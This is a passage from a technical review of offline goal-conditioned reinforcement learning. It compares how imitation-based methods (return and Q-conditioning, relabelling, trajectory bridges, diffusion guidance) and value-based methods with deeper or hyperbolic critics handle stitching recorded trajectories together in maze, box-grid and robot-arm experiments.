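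The comparison somewhat favours the repaired policies. Lawson and colleagues found the weight on the extra objective sensitive to the robot and the size of the maze, so they tried four weights per task and reported the best result. Plain GCBC has no such weight to tune. On the camera tasks, the choice of baseline also matters, because BYOL-γ encodes the state and the goal separately, while ordinary GCBC processes the two images together. GCBC with separate encoders averaged only 17 on the three camera tasks, against 34 for ordinary GCBC and 37 for BYOL-γ. The new objective therefore more than doubled the score of a matching network, but most of that gain only made up for the drop caused by separate encoding.

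Lawson and colleagues also placed goals at increasing distances along the route to each final goal. Every method's success fell once the goal was more than four maze cells away, the longest distance any recording covers. BYOL-γ's success fell most slowly, but in an added "giant" maze all methods scored zero on the furthest goals.

Adding a second policy that proposes subgoals helped further. On seven of the tasks, plain GCBC averaged 27 and HIQL, which learns its values by TD learning, averaged 63. BYOL-γ with subgoals averaged 45, closing half of the gap. In the two ant mazes with camera images, it scored about the same as HIQL (84 and 31 against 87 and 28), but in the large ant maze with exact positions it scored 29 against HIQL's 67.

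*Temporal Representation Alignment* tested the contrastive loss on a physical robot arm that handles objects on a table, using the set-up of BridgeData, a collection of robot recordings. The user gives the goal as an image or a written instruction, such as to put all the food items in a bowl. The paper reports that adding the loss improved performance on long tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. The loss acts only during training, so the robot runs an ordinary conditioned policy. In Lawson and colleagues' simulations, the same kind of loss lowered success in both ant mazes with camera images, so its benefit seems to depend on the data. They suggest that representation learning may help more with larger collections of images, which would fit the robot result.

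### Requesting the best return that a state allows

Ordinary return conditioning conditions the policy on the total return of a single recording, even in states from which another recording did better. The method in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* instead conditions the policy in each state on the best return that any recording achieved from there.

In the example of the two couriers, one earned €50 before noon and €30 after, and the other earned €20 and then €60. Both were at the same place at noon. Both shifts total €80, so the program requests 80 in the morning and the policy copies either morning with equal probability. At noon, the best recorded afternoon is the second courier's €60, so the policy copies that one. Over the whole shift it earns €110 half the time and €80 otherwise. The average is €95, compared with €80 for ordinary return conditioning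 and €110 for the best possible plan.

The labels do not distinguish the two mornings, because the €50 morning's label still includes the return from the poor afternoon that followed it. The paper adds relabelling passes to fix this. Each pass works backwards through a recording and replaces the return from each step with the reward at that step plus the best known return from the next state, if this is larger. After one pass, the first courier's shift is labelled 50 + 60 = 110 and the second's 20 + 60 = 80. The program now requests 110 in the morning, and the policy copies the €50 morning. The paper proves that, in a deterministic environment with episodes of H steps, H − 1 passes yield the best policy that uses only recorded actions.

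This relabelling rule is the TD update from the first section without the discount. The paper describes it as a natural extension of return conditioning towards dynamic programming, and notes that each pass relies only on returns calculated in the previous pass. The policy still learns by imitation, but its labels are values passed from one recording to another.

In large environments, the program has to predict the best return for states that occur only once. Ordinary regression predicts the average return, so the paper tests two methods that predict near the top of the range instead. *Quantile regression* at level 0.95 predicts a number that 95% of returns fall below. *Expectile regression* at level 0.95 minimises squared errors but counts underestimates 19 times as heavily as overestimates. If nine recordings returned 0 and one returned 10, expectile regression at level 0.9 predicts 5,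 a return that no recording achieved, while quantile regression at 0.95 predicts 10. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, quantile regression recovers the best return exactly given enough data, and that expectile regression can fail to do so.

The right level depends on how rare the good recordings are. In one maze test, some recordings ran from the left to the goal, and the rest started at the bottom and moved upwards without reaching it. When 10% of the recordings were successful, a policy starting at the bottom reached the goal with level 0.95 but not with 0.85. When 1% were successful, it needed 0.99, and 0.90 failed. The layout resembles stitch-easy, where plain RvS had already succeeded. The test shows that an estimate can replace a target chosen by hand, but it does not include a distracting route like the one that made RvS fail on stitch-hard.

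On nine D4RL datasets of running robots, RvS scored totals of 491, 524 and 503 with each of three fixed targets. Requesting the estimated best return instead raised the total to 602 with quantile regression and 588 with expectile regression. The Decision Transformer gained less, from 673 to 688. These scores come from the version without relabelling passes.

The same change barely raised scores in the medium-sized ant mazes of D4RL. RvS went from at most 0.2 to at most 0.5, and the Decision Transformer from 0 to at most 3.4. The ant is rewarded only when it reaches the goal, so the best return from a state is probably a poor guide to which direction leads there. Also adding a learned Q-function to the policy's training loss, as in an existing method called QT, raised the score on one of the medium datasets to about 50. QT itself scored 59.

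### Requesting the best chance of arrival

A return also labels the same state inconsistently. If a successful recording and a failed one both pass through a junction, the junction gets a return of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. *QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the return carries any usable signal in an ant-maze dataset. The return distinguished between only 25% of state-action pairs, while estimated Q-values distinguished between 92%.

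Two related methods replace the return with such an estimate. In both, the Q-value of an action is the discounted probability that the behaviour policy reaches the goal after taking it. The program estimates this in three stages:

1. Train a generative model on relabelled recordings to predict which future states follow a given state and action. The probability that the model assigns to a goal is the Q-value.
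2. Use expectile regression to predict, for each state and goal, the highest Q-value among the recorded actions.
3. Train the policy to copy the recorded action given the state, the goal and the Q-value. At test time, request the predicted highest value.

Lei, Zhuang and colleagues use a conditional variational autoencoder as the generative model. It produces only a lower bound on the probability, which they tighten by sampling. The autoencoder took 1% to 10% of the training time in most of their mazes and 26% in the smallest. Lei, Wang and colleagues use a *normalising flow*, an invertible network that maps goals to points from a simple bell-shaped distribution. The probability density of a goal is the density of its point multiplied by the factor by which the network stretches space there, so the program can calculate it exactly. In their tests, the policies did better with the flow than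 with the autoencoder or a contrastive estimate, and worst with no Q-value.

Neither method updates one estimate from another, and Lei, Zhuang and colleagues present this as the methods' advantage over TD learning. They illustrate the method with two trajectories that cross, as in the five-state world. Going up from the start leads to the crossing, and they give this action a probability of ½ of reaching the goal and going right a probability of 0. But ½ is the probability for a courier who chooses anew at the crossing. Their generative model trains on goals from later in the same trajectory, and no trajectory runs from that start to that goal. A model that fitted those data perfectly would assign 0 to both actions, as Monte Carlo learning does to the two roads out of A. Any stitching must therefore come from an imperfect model generalising to state–goal pairs absent from its training data.

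The generalisation helps in practice. On the divided mazes that Ghugare and colleagues built, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues' method improved both RvS and the Decision Transformer in all the point mazes. Its probability of beating temporal goal augmentation on a random task was 77.5% in the point mazes and 62% in the ant mazes. In the large ant maze, most success rates stayed near zero.

The numbers are larger on the D4RL ant mazes, but the evidence is weaker. The table shows total scores over six datasets, where a perfect policy would score about 600. Each paper copied its baseline scores from earlier work.

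| Method | How it learns values | Total in the 2025 paper | Total in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | Not at all | 126 | 126 |
| RvS with a goal as the outcome | Not at all | – | 317 |
| Lei, Zhuang and colleagues' method | Autoencoder | 316 | – |
| QHyer | Normalising flow | – | 483 |
| CQL | TD learning | 371 | 304 |
| Implicit Q-learning | TD learning | 432 | 378 |

Lei, Zhuang and colleagues' method, QHyer, more than doubled the Decision Transformer's total. But it only matched RvS, a 2021 method that needed no Q-values because its developers gave it the goal's location. Lei, Zhuang and colleagues say that these datasets contain no complete trajectory from start to goal, whereas Ghugare and colleagues had found that most of the test pairs do occur in them. QHyer beat implicit Q-learning by 105 points in its own paper's table, but by only 51 points when compared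 with the higher score that the other paper reports for implicit Q-learning.

QHyer also changes the network by combining the transformer's attention with Mamba, a recurrent component that learns how much of the past to keep. On OGBench data for moving one cube, QHyer scored 84 with both components and 74 with attention alone, using the same Q-values. On a noisier dataset for the same task, the scores were 95 and 60. Part of its success therefore comes from the network rather than the request. On the two-cube task, it scored 56, against 1 for plain GCBC and 57 for the best method in the MSPR comparison.

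### Joining recordings before training

Ordinary cloning would have learned the ride from A to C if the courier's log had contained one, so a program could add the missing stretch of road to the log. This is difficult on a robot with cameras, because no two images are identical and the program has to generate the movements that lead from one recorded moment to another.

Ren, Hou and Song (2026), in *Needlework*, solve this for short stretches with an algorithm called NEEDLE. It looks for pairs of moments, a source and a target, that a short sequence of new movements, or *bridge*, could connect. The bridge may skip a detour within one successful recording, switch from one successful recording to a quicker one, or lead from a failed recording to a successful one. The algorithm works as follows:

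1. Use the similarity of encoded images to find candidate targets for each source.
2. Draw several sequences of movements from a generative model that trained on short recorded segments.
3. Pass each sequence to a second network, the *verifier*, which predicts whether the movements reach the target and after how many steps.
4. Keep the accepted bridge with the fewest steps to success, counting the bridge and the rest of the target's recording. If the source recording itself succeeded, the bridge must also save steps.
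5. Train the policy by cloning on the original recordings and the bridges together.

If a recording has 90 steps left at the source, the bridge takes 10, and the target's recording has 50 steps left, the bridge saves 90 − (10 + 50) = 30 steps. To train the verifier, Ren and colleagues pair a recorded sequence of movements with the moment it reached as a positive example. As negatives, they pair the same movements with a moment too far ahead and with one from another recording. They set a high acceptance threshold because a false positive puts a wrong instruction into the training data.

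The experiments used a two-armed robot to fold sweaters and place dishes in a rack. People had demonstrated both tasks with handheld devices. Each policy made 50 attempts per task from matched starting positions. Training on the edited recordings raised success over the strongest other method for each task by 24 percentage points on the sweaters (12 more successful attempts) and 18 on the dishes (9 more). The other policies failed mostly by repeating a clumsy movement from the demonstrations, such as folding and unfolding the same sleeve.

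In simulation, Ren and colleagues used 40 successful demonstrations and 150 failures for each of three object-handling tasks. Their method beat plain cloning by 8.4 points on average. It also beat every other method they tried, including IDQL, which learns values by TD learning. All the methods used the same vision network and policy architecture, so the difference came from the training data and objective.

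The verifier was essential, since success on the hardest task fell from 53.2% to 20.4% when Ren and colleagues trained on the same number of unchecked bridges. Its checks are still far from perfect. When they replayed accepted bridges in the simulator, 61% to 78% ended within 5 centimetres of the target, depending on the task. The method tolerates these errors because the policy learns from a bridge only up to its end, and learns what comes next from real recordings.

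Most of these gains reflect better use of skills already in the data, since every successful demonstration completes the whole task. The bridges from failed recordings come closer to the courier's problem, because they start in situations from which no recorded movement led to success. When Ren and colleagues reset the simulator to randomly chosen moments from failed attempts, the policy recovered more often than both plain cloning and the best of the other methods. However, the experiments tested the robots only on tasks that the demonstrators had performed.

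The method also needs imperfect data. With near-optimal demonstrations of three other tasks, it improved success by at most four points, and not at all on one task. Ren and colleagues add that short bridges may not be enough when a movement needs sustained contact or feedback along the way.

### Amplifying the effect of the goal

Unlike the earlier repairs, which add information, guidance makes greater use of the information a conditioned policy already has. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique. It comes from image generators, where it makes pictures follow a written description more closely.

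A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and removes noise from them in steps until an action remains. At each step, the network can calculate a correction for the requested goal and another without any goal. Guidance takes the correction without a goal and adds w times the difference between the two. With w = 1 this gives the ordinary conditioned policy, and a larger w exaggerates whatever the goal changes. The ideal version of the resulting policy is

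π_w(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s) × (π(a | s, g) / β(a | s))ʷ,

where β is the policy without a goal and π the policy with one. The Bayes formula for OCBC makes the ratio π/β proportional to the Q-value, so guidance multiplies the old action probabilities by the Q-value raised to the power w.

In the neglected-arm game, ordinary conditioning on success pulls the good arm half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. With w = 2, the weights are 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 for the good arm and 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 for the poor one, so the policy pulls the good arm 90% of the time and succeeds 82% of the time. With w = 3, it succeeds 89% of the time. Two and three rounds of repeated imitation would reach the same success rates, but guidance needs no new data. In longer tasks the two procedures differ, because the Q-values in the ratio are still based on what the old policy did after the first action.

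Frans and colleagues found that performance on offline RL tasks rose reliably with the guidance weight, and that guidance improved GCBC without an explicit value function. Guidance therefore removes much of the caution that Russo found in success conditioning. With two arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, one round of imitation barely changes the policy, whereas a weight of 100 makes it pull the better arm 88% of the time. But at that weight, if the networks overestimate the ratio for one arm by 2%, the error grows to a factor of about seven.

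Guidance does not help with the parcel for C. The policy with a goal has no training examples for that request at A, so the difference between it and the policy without a goal is a guess. A larger guidance weight makes the policy follow that guess more strongly.

### Whether the repairs rescued imitation

There is a case that imitation itself did not cause the original failures. The policies in these experiments learn to copy actions, and most of the added networks learn from recorded outcomes rather than their own estimates, so they avoid the instability that drove researchers away from TD learning. The repaired policies also beat TD methods in several comparisons. BYOL-γ outscored every value method without subgoals on average, QHyer outscored implicit Q-learning in the ant mazes, and Ren and colleagues' edited data gave better results than IDQL. If imitation had been the problem, changes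 to the encoder or the data should not have helped this much.

The opposite answer is that the repairs work by reintroducing values. Lei, Zhuang and colleagues estimate Q-values explicitly. The successor representation holds the value of every state for every goal, and Ren and colleagues rank their bridges by the number of steps left to success, which is a Monte Carlo value. The ratio used in guidance is also a Q-value, up to a constant factor. In the mazes where plain OCBC does worst, the largest improvements also tended to need TD learning. In the medium ant mazes, for example, requesting the best recorded return hardly helped without a learned Q-function.

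The two sides partly disagree about definitions. Most of the repaired methods count as RL if RL is defined by the use of values, but only the versions with relabelling passes or TD learning count if it is defined by updating estimates from other estimates. For unseen skills, it is more useful to ask whether a repair can carry information from one recording to another. The table applies this test to the courier at A with a parcel for C, assuming that every network fits its training data perfectly and that position alone defines the state.

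| Repair | Updates estimates from other estimates? | What it gives the courier at A |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL-γ | No | North, if the encodings of B and C end up close together |
| Requesting the best recorded return | No | North half the time, since both roads have a best return of 0 |
| The same with relabelling passes | Yes | North every time |
| Requesting the highest Q-value | No | No preference, since both roads have a Q-value of 0 |
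| Bridges between recordings | No | Movements that lead from Monday's ride into Wednesday's |
| Guidance | No | A stronger version of the network's guess |

Only the relabelling passes and the bridges solve the problem without relying on how a network generalises, and the bridges do so only if the verifier accepts the right ones. The Q-conditioned methods still improved on plain OCBC in mazes with missing pairs, where the perfect-fit analysis predicts no gain, so their networks must have generalised usefully between nearby places.

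## Experiments on network size and the learning rule

The repairs in the last section assume that TD learning can stitch recordings together and that imitation needs help to do so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents this as the standard view, but adds that trouble with stitching does not make the Decision Transformer weak in general. In October 2025 Bortkiewicz and colleagues challenged the idea that only TD learning stitches. They compared TD with MC learning on start–goal pairs held out from the training tasks, and reported that MC methods often succeed too and that a larger network helps more than a different learning rule. OCBC, like MC learning, learns only from single recordings, so a larger network might help it in the same way.

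### Why TD learning also needs a network that generalises

As the comparison of the ant and the fly showed, two recordings seldom pass through exactly the same state except in small environments. The chance shrinks as the state includes more numbers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated ant whose state has 29 numbers. Even if each number could only be high or low, there would be 2²⁹, or about 537 million, possible states, and two recordings would hardly ever share one.

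TD learning relies on a neural network to treat different visits to B alike. MC learning needs the network to generalize as OCBC does, from the pairs (A, B) and (B, C) to the pair (A, C), and researchers commonly believed the network would fail to do this.

### Two tests with boxes on a grid

Bortkiewicz and colleagues built a world in which they could check exactly which states had occurred. An agent walks in four directions on a square board, lifts boxes and puts them down. The goal is a picture of the board with the boxes in the right places. There are no walls, and the agent can lift any box again, so it never gets stuck. The board looks simple but can have many states. Three boxes on a 4 × 4 board have 560 arrangements, and eight boxes on a 5 × 5 board have more than a million.

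In the *Quarters* test, every training task starts with all the boxes in one quarter of the board, and the agent has to move them to a neighbouring quarter. At test time it has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by combining two moves of the kind it trained on, passing through a neighbouring quarter.

In the *Few-to-Many* test, the boxes can be anywhere. Training tasks start with some boxes already on their targets, but the test starts with none in place. For example, an agent might train on moving two boxes out of three and then have to move all three.

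Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested three algorithms. The deep Q-network (DQN) predicts returns, with a reward of 1 when every box is in place. Contrastive RL (CRL) and C-learning train classifiers to tell whether a goal came later in the same trajectory as a given state and action. CRL is an MC method, while DQN and C-learning come in both TD and MC versions. All three learn a *critic*, a network that scores actions, and pick actions at random with a preference for high scores, without a separate policy network. The researchers tuned the choice to be about as random as picking uniformly among three of the six actions.

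The agents collected their own data, 500 million steps in all, and the researchers trained each method five times. (The paper gives the number of network updates as 5 million in one place and 1 million in another.)

### One box, then four

In Quarters, on a 6 × 6 board, the TD version of DQN solved the diagonal test almost perfectly with one box. CRL and the MC version of C-learning both did much worse on the test than on their training tasks. With more boxes, only DQN kept a useful success rate, and it too fell to 0% with four boxes.

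An agent that solves its training tasks efficiently keeps all the boxes within two neighbouring quarters. The table shows what share of all possible arrangements meet this condition, which helps to explain the decline.

| Boxes | Possible arrangements | Share with all boxes within two neighbouring quarters | DQN on the diagonal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 100% | Near perfect |
| 2 | 630 | 74% | Lower |
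| 3 | 7,140 | 41% | Lower still |
| 4 | 58,905 | 20% | 0% |

An agent with four boxes can leave the familiar arrangements in a single trip by carrying one box straight to the diagonal quarter while the other three stay behind. The critic then has to score boards unlike any it has trained on. Bortkiewicz and colleagues saw more failures of this kind as they added boxes. They call a test *open* if good solutions are likely to leave the familiar states and *closed* if they can stay inside them. DQN's collapse in an open test therefore combines two problems, joining trips and handling unfamiliar states.

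The one-box task has no such mixture. The box can stand anywhere on the board during training, so only the pairing of start and goal is new. TD learning succeeded on this task while the MC methods fell short, which is the study's cleanest evidence for the conventional view. However, DQN differs from CRL and C-learning in more than the learning rule, and the Quarters comparison did not include an MC version of DQN.

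### Where Monte Carlo methods kept up

The results look quite different on Few-to-Many, a closed test. On a 5 × 5 board, CRL did well at moving four boxes after training on tasks that required moving only three. The gap between training and test success grew for every method as more boxes started in place, and DQN did best on the hardest versions.

The researchers then ran a closer comparison with three boxes, one of which started in place during training. The TD version of DQN had almost no gap, and CRL and both versions of C-learning had small ones. The MC version of DQN performed poorly, probably because it explored badly, according to the researchers. So the learning rule made little difference to C-learning but a large difference to DQN.

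This test may be easier than its label suggests. Bortkiewicz and colleagues class it as generalised stitching, in which the recordings share no waypoint, because no training task starts with every box out of place. But suppose the boxes stand at 1, 2 and 3 and belong at 4, 5 and 6. After the agent carries one box from 1 to 4, two boxes remain out of place, which is a task it has trained on. Relabelling provides training data for the first move, since training episodes contain many moments when the agent has moved one box and not yet the next. Both pieces include the arrangement (4, 2, 3), so this looks like exact stitching in a closed world. The agent can also start with any misplaced box, so a network that scored each box more or less separately could solve the new task without stitching.

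The agent may also have seen some of the test pairs during training, because the researchers controlled its tasks but not its actions. If it lifted the box that was already in place and also moved the other two, relabelling turned that episode into an example of the test task. The paper does not report how often this happened. It could not happen in the divided mazes of Ghugare and colleagues, where the agent learned from fixed recordings.

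### Larger critics

To test the effect of network size, Bortkiewicz and colleagues replaced the usual critic, which has two layers of 256 units, with one that has eight layers of 1,024 units and roughly a hundred times as many weights. The larger critic raised success on the Few-to-Many test and narrowed the gap between training and test for both TD and MC methods. The MC version of DQN, the TD version of C-learning, and CRL gained the most.

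From this they concluded that network size matters more for stitching than the choice between TD and MC learning. What appears to be a later version of the paper on the ICML website, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, has a more careful abstract. It drops this comparison and reports that TD methods are slightly better and that their advantage shrinks as networks grow.

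The experiments with larger critics covered only Few-to-Many, where the learning rule mattered least. There are no results for a larger critic on Quarters with one box, where the learning rule mattered most, so nobody knows whether size would have closed the gap. The larger critics also had shortcut connections between layers and a different activation function, so the gains may not all come from size.

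Bortkiewicz and colleagues also tried a *quasimetric* critic, which scores actions by the kind of direction-dependent distance that QRL learns. On Few-to-Many it learned more slowly than ordinary CRL, solved fewer test tasks and had a wider gap. They suspect that the extra structure hurt performance because moving boxes from one arrangement to another takes as many steps as moving them back.

### Why extra layers did not help the Decision Transformer

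Ghugare and colleagues had found that adding layers did not change the Decision Transformer's performance on unseen pairs. Both findings can be true, because the two experiments differ in more than network size.

CRL's critic uses the same kind of contrast as *Temporal Representation Alignment*, so it trains on the combination of A, the north road and C as a false pair labelled "does not follow". The east road gets the same label, so the choice between the roads depends on how the network generalises. An OCBC policy, by contrast, never trains on A together with C.

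The form of the critic may help. In Wang and colleagues' version, the score is the distance between an encoding of the state and action and an encoding of the goal, so it obeys the triangle inequality. If the encoding of "north from A" lies close to that of B, and B's two encodings lie close to each other and to that of C, then "north from A" cannot lie far from C, even though training on false pairs pushes them apart. Training on neighbouring pairs thus limits the score of a pair that never occurred. An ordinary policy network has no such constraint on its output.

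The source of the data also matters. The agents in the box experiments and in Wang and colleagues' study collected new data as they learned, while the Decision Transformer had only its fixed recordings. Wang and colleagues trained three networks at once to separate the effect of depth on data collection from its effect on learning. One, the collector, gathered all the data, and a deep and a shallow network learned from those data without acting. With a deep collector, the deep learner did far better than the shallow one. With a shallow collector, which explored less of the environment, both did badly. Extra depth therefore helped only when the data covered enough of the environment, and it cannot widen the coverage of a fixed dataset.

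The third difference is how the agent uses what it has learned. An agent with a critic compares the actions and favours the one with the highest score, however rarely it took that action before, whereas under OCBC a rare action stays rare. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the two can differ on the same fixed data. On OGBench's 16-button puzzle, which requires stitching, its CRL agent succeeded 58% of the time, against published scores of 0% for GCBC and 26% for GCIQL. On the smaller nine-button puzzle, GCIQL did better than CRL, scoring 95% to 28%. CRL had a more expressive policy than the published baselines, which may explain part of its lead over GCBC. Still, the scores show that MC values can be useful for stitching on fixed data, and that a success for MC learning is little evidence that imitation would also succeed.

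Bortkiewicz and colleagues did not test any OCBC method, which limits what their study can show here. They acknowledge other limits: a simple grid with few actions, rewards only for complete success, a small set of algorithms and no separate policy network. The last is particularly relevant because OCBC trains only a policy network.

### Deeper networks for imitation

Wang and colleagues made imitation policies deeper as a side experiment to their work on CRL. Most RL networks have two to five layers, while theirs had up to 1,024. Their networks combine shortcut connections, layer normalisation (which keeps the signal in each layer at a steady scale) and a smooth activation function. Without these parts, extra depth helped much less or not at all.

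| Method | Data | Effect of extra depth |
|---|---|---|
| CRL (MC values) | Collected while learning, ten tasks | Large gains, often 2 to 50 times the time spent at the goal |
| CRL (MC values) | Fixed, three OGBench tasks | Sharp decline on two, slight gain on the medium ant maze with short recordings |
| GCBC | Fixed, medium ant maze with short recordings | Better |
| GCBC | Collected while learning | Better on one easy pushing task; no meaningful success on an open-field humanoid task or the big ant maze |
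| Plain cloning | Fixed, giant ant maze with long recordings | No gain |
| Three standard TD methods | Collected while learning | None, or worse, beyond four layers |

The GCBC result on fixed data is the most direct evidence that size can help imitation on a stitching dataset, and it goes against the finding for the Decision Transformer. However, it covers only the medium maze, which is fairly easy. The usual GCBC network already does far better there than in the large maze, where Wang and colleagues did not try the deeper network. A higher score in the medium maze also does not show that the policy got better at joining recordings, because GCBC fails there on long recordings for other reasons as well.

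Their clearest test of stitching used CRL. An ant trained in a U-shaped maze on goals at most 3 units from its start, then had to reach goals 4 to 6 units away, on the other side of the wall. Networks with 4 layers reached only the nearest goal, those with 16 did moderately well, and those with 64 sometimes reached the furthest one. Plots of the critics' scores in a related maze suggest why. The shallow critic gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the deep critic's scores followed the corridor. As on the box board, the agent explored for itself, so the restriction applied to its training goals but not to all the data it collected.

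One result in the table appears to conflict with the box experiments, in which TD methods did gain from a larger critic. Wang and colleagues' TD methods used a separate policy network and continuous actions, while Bortkiewicz and colleagues' used neither. Wang and colleagues also point out that CRL learns by classification, which earlier work had linked to better scaling. C-learning, the TD method that gained most in the box experiments, learns by classification too.

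The type of policy network also affects how well imitation scores. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) lists scores for a rolling point in OGBench's large maze. Ordinary cloning reached 25, and cloning with a flow policy, which can represent several different good actions instead of blending them into one, reached 71. No value method scored above 50, and a plain MC method got 4. CRL scored 33, which is close to its usual score on long recordings and far above its score on short ones, so the data were probably long recordings. The result is therefore weak evidence about joining short recordings, but it does show that an outdated policy network can make imitation look much worse than it is.

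The learning rule alone does not determine how well a method scores on short recordings either. In Chidambaram Adaikkappan and colleagues' averages over their stitch datasets with exact positions, the TD method GCIQL scored 32, the same as GCBC, while HIQL, which also uses TD values, scored 87. CRL scored 30, and the quasimetric method QRL scored 52.

One reason researchers would still like imitation to scale, according to Lawson and colleagues, is that TD learning's instability makes it hard to scale up on fixed data, whereas cloning has already been used to train large robot models on big collections of demonstrations. These models still often fail at new combinations of familiar behaviour, and demonstrations are expensive to collect. If a bigger network were enough to fix these failures, it would cost less than collecting more demonstrations, but so far the evidence that this works for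 OCBC comes from one maze.

### What can stand in for size

If deep critics do better because they learn the layout of a maze, a network with a better built-in measure of distance should need less depth. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* by changing the space in which CRL measures distance. In ordinary flat space, two points on either side of a wall are close together. In *hyperbolic* space, the room around a point grows exponentially with distance, much as the number of twigs on a tree grows with the number of forks. This makes the space nearly flat at small scales and tree-like at large ones. By measuring distance along the corridors, Klein and colleagues showed that a winding maze has the same structure.

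With 16 layers, the change adds about 0.26% to the number of weights. On a maze for a simulated humanoid, a network with 64 hyperbolic layers did better than Wang and colleagues' network with 1,024 ordinary layers, trained more than 12 times faster and had about a thirteenth of the weights. In a case study on an ant maze, ordinary critics tended to steer the ant straight at the wall, and hyperbolic ones did not. Hyperbolic layers gave no such benefit on the humanoid task without walls, because the shortest route there is a straight line. So some of the apparent benefit of scale probably came from making up for a measure of distance that is ill-suited to learning a maze's layout. All these agents learned CRL critics from data they collected themselves, so the result is only indirect evidence about imitation.

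Korniak and colleagues instead changed the input, giving the CRL critic three consecutive actions to score rather than one, on the idea that a short sequence is a better clue to where an agent is heading. Success rose by 93% on average over 11 tasks with self-collected data and by 32% over 18 manipulation tasks with fixed data. The gains were largest with noisy recordings, where a single action carries little information. On one noisy version of the 16-button puzzle, success rose from 1% to 42%. In ant mazes with exploratory recordings, success hardly changed (8% against 9%).

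Quasimetric critics also look better outside the box world. When Chidambaram Adaikkappan and colleagues compared methods on short recordings of a point rolling through a maze, QRL scored 80 and their own method scored 58. In *Scaling Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multistep Quasimetric Distances*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2026) learned such distances over many steps at a time. They report stitching several steps together on a physical robot arm, from camera recordings without reward labels, in the Bridge set-up that *Temporal Representation Alignment* had used for its robot tests.

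Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) proposed a learning rule that is neither TD nor MC. Their method, Transitive Reinforcement Learning, estimates the value of a long trip from the values of two shorter ones that meet in the middle. TD learning passes value back one step at a time, so a trip of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 updates in a row, and each adds some error. Halving the trip repeatedly takes about ten updates in a row. For the courier, the method would look for a place between A and C, such as B, for which both halves of the trip are known. In the large point maze from the *Recursive Value Learning* comparison, Transitive Reinforcement Learning scored 33, about the same as a TD method that uses several steps of reward at once (31) and less than half the score of the flow cloning policy.
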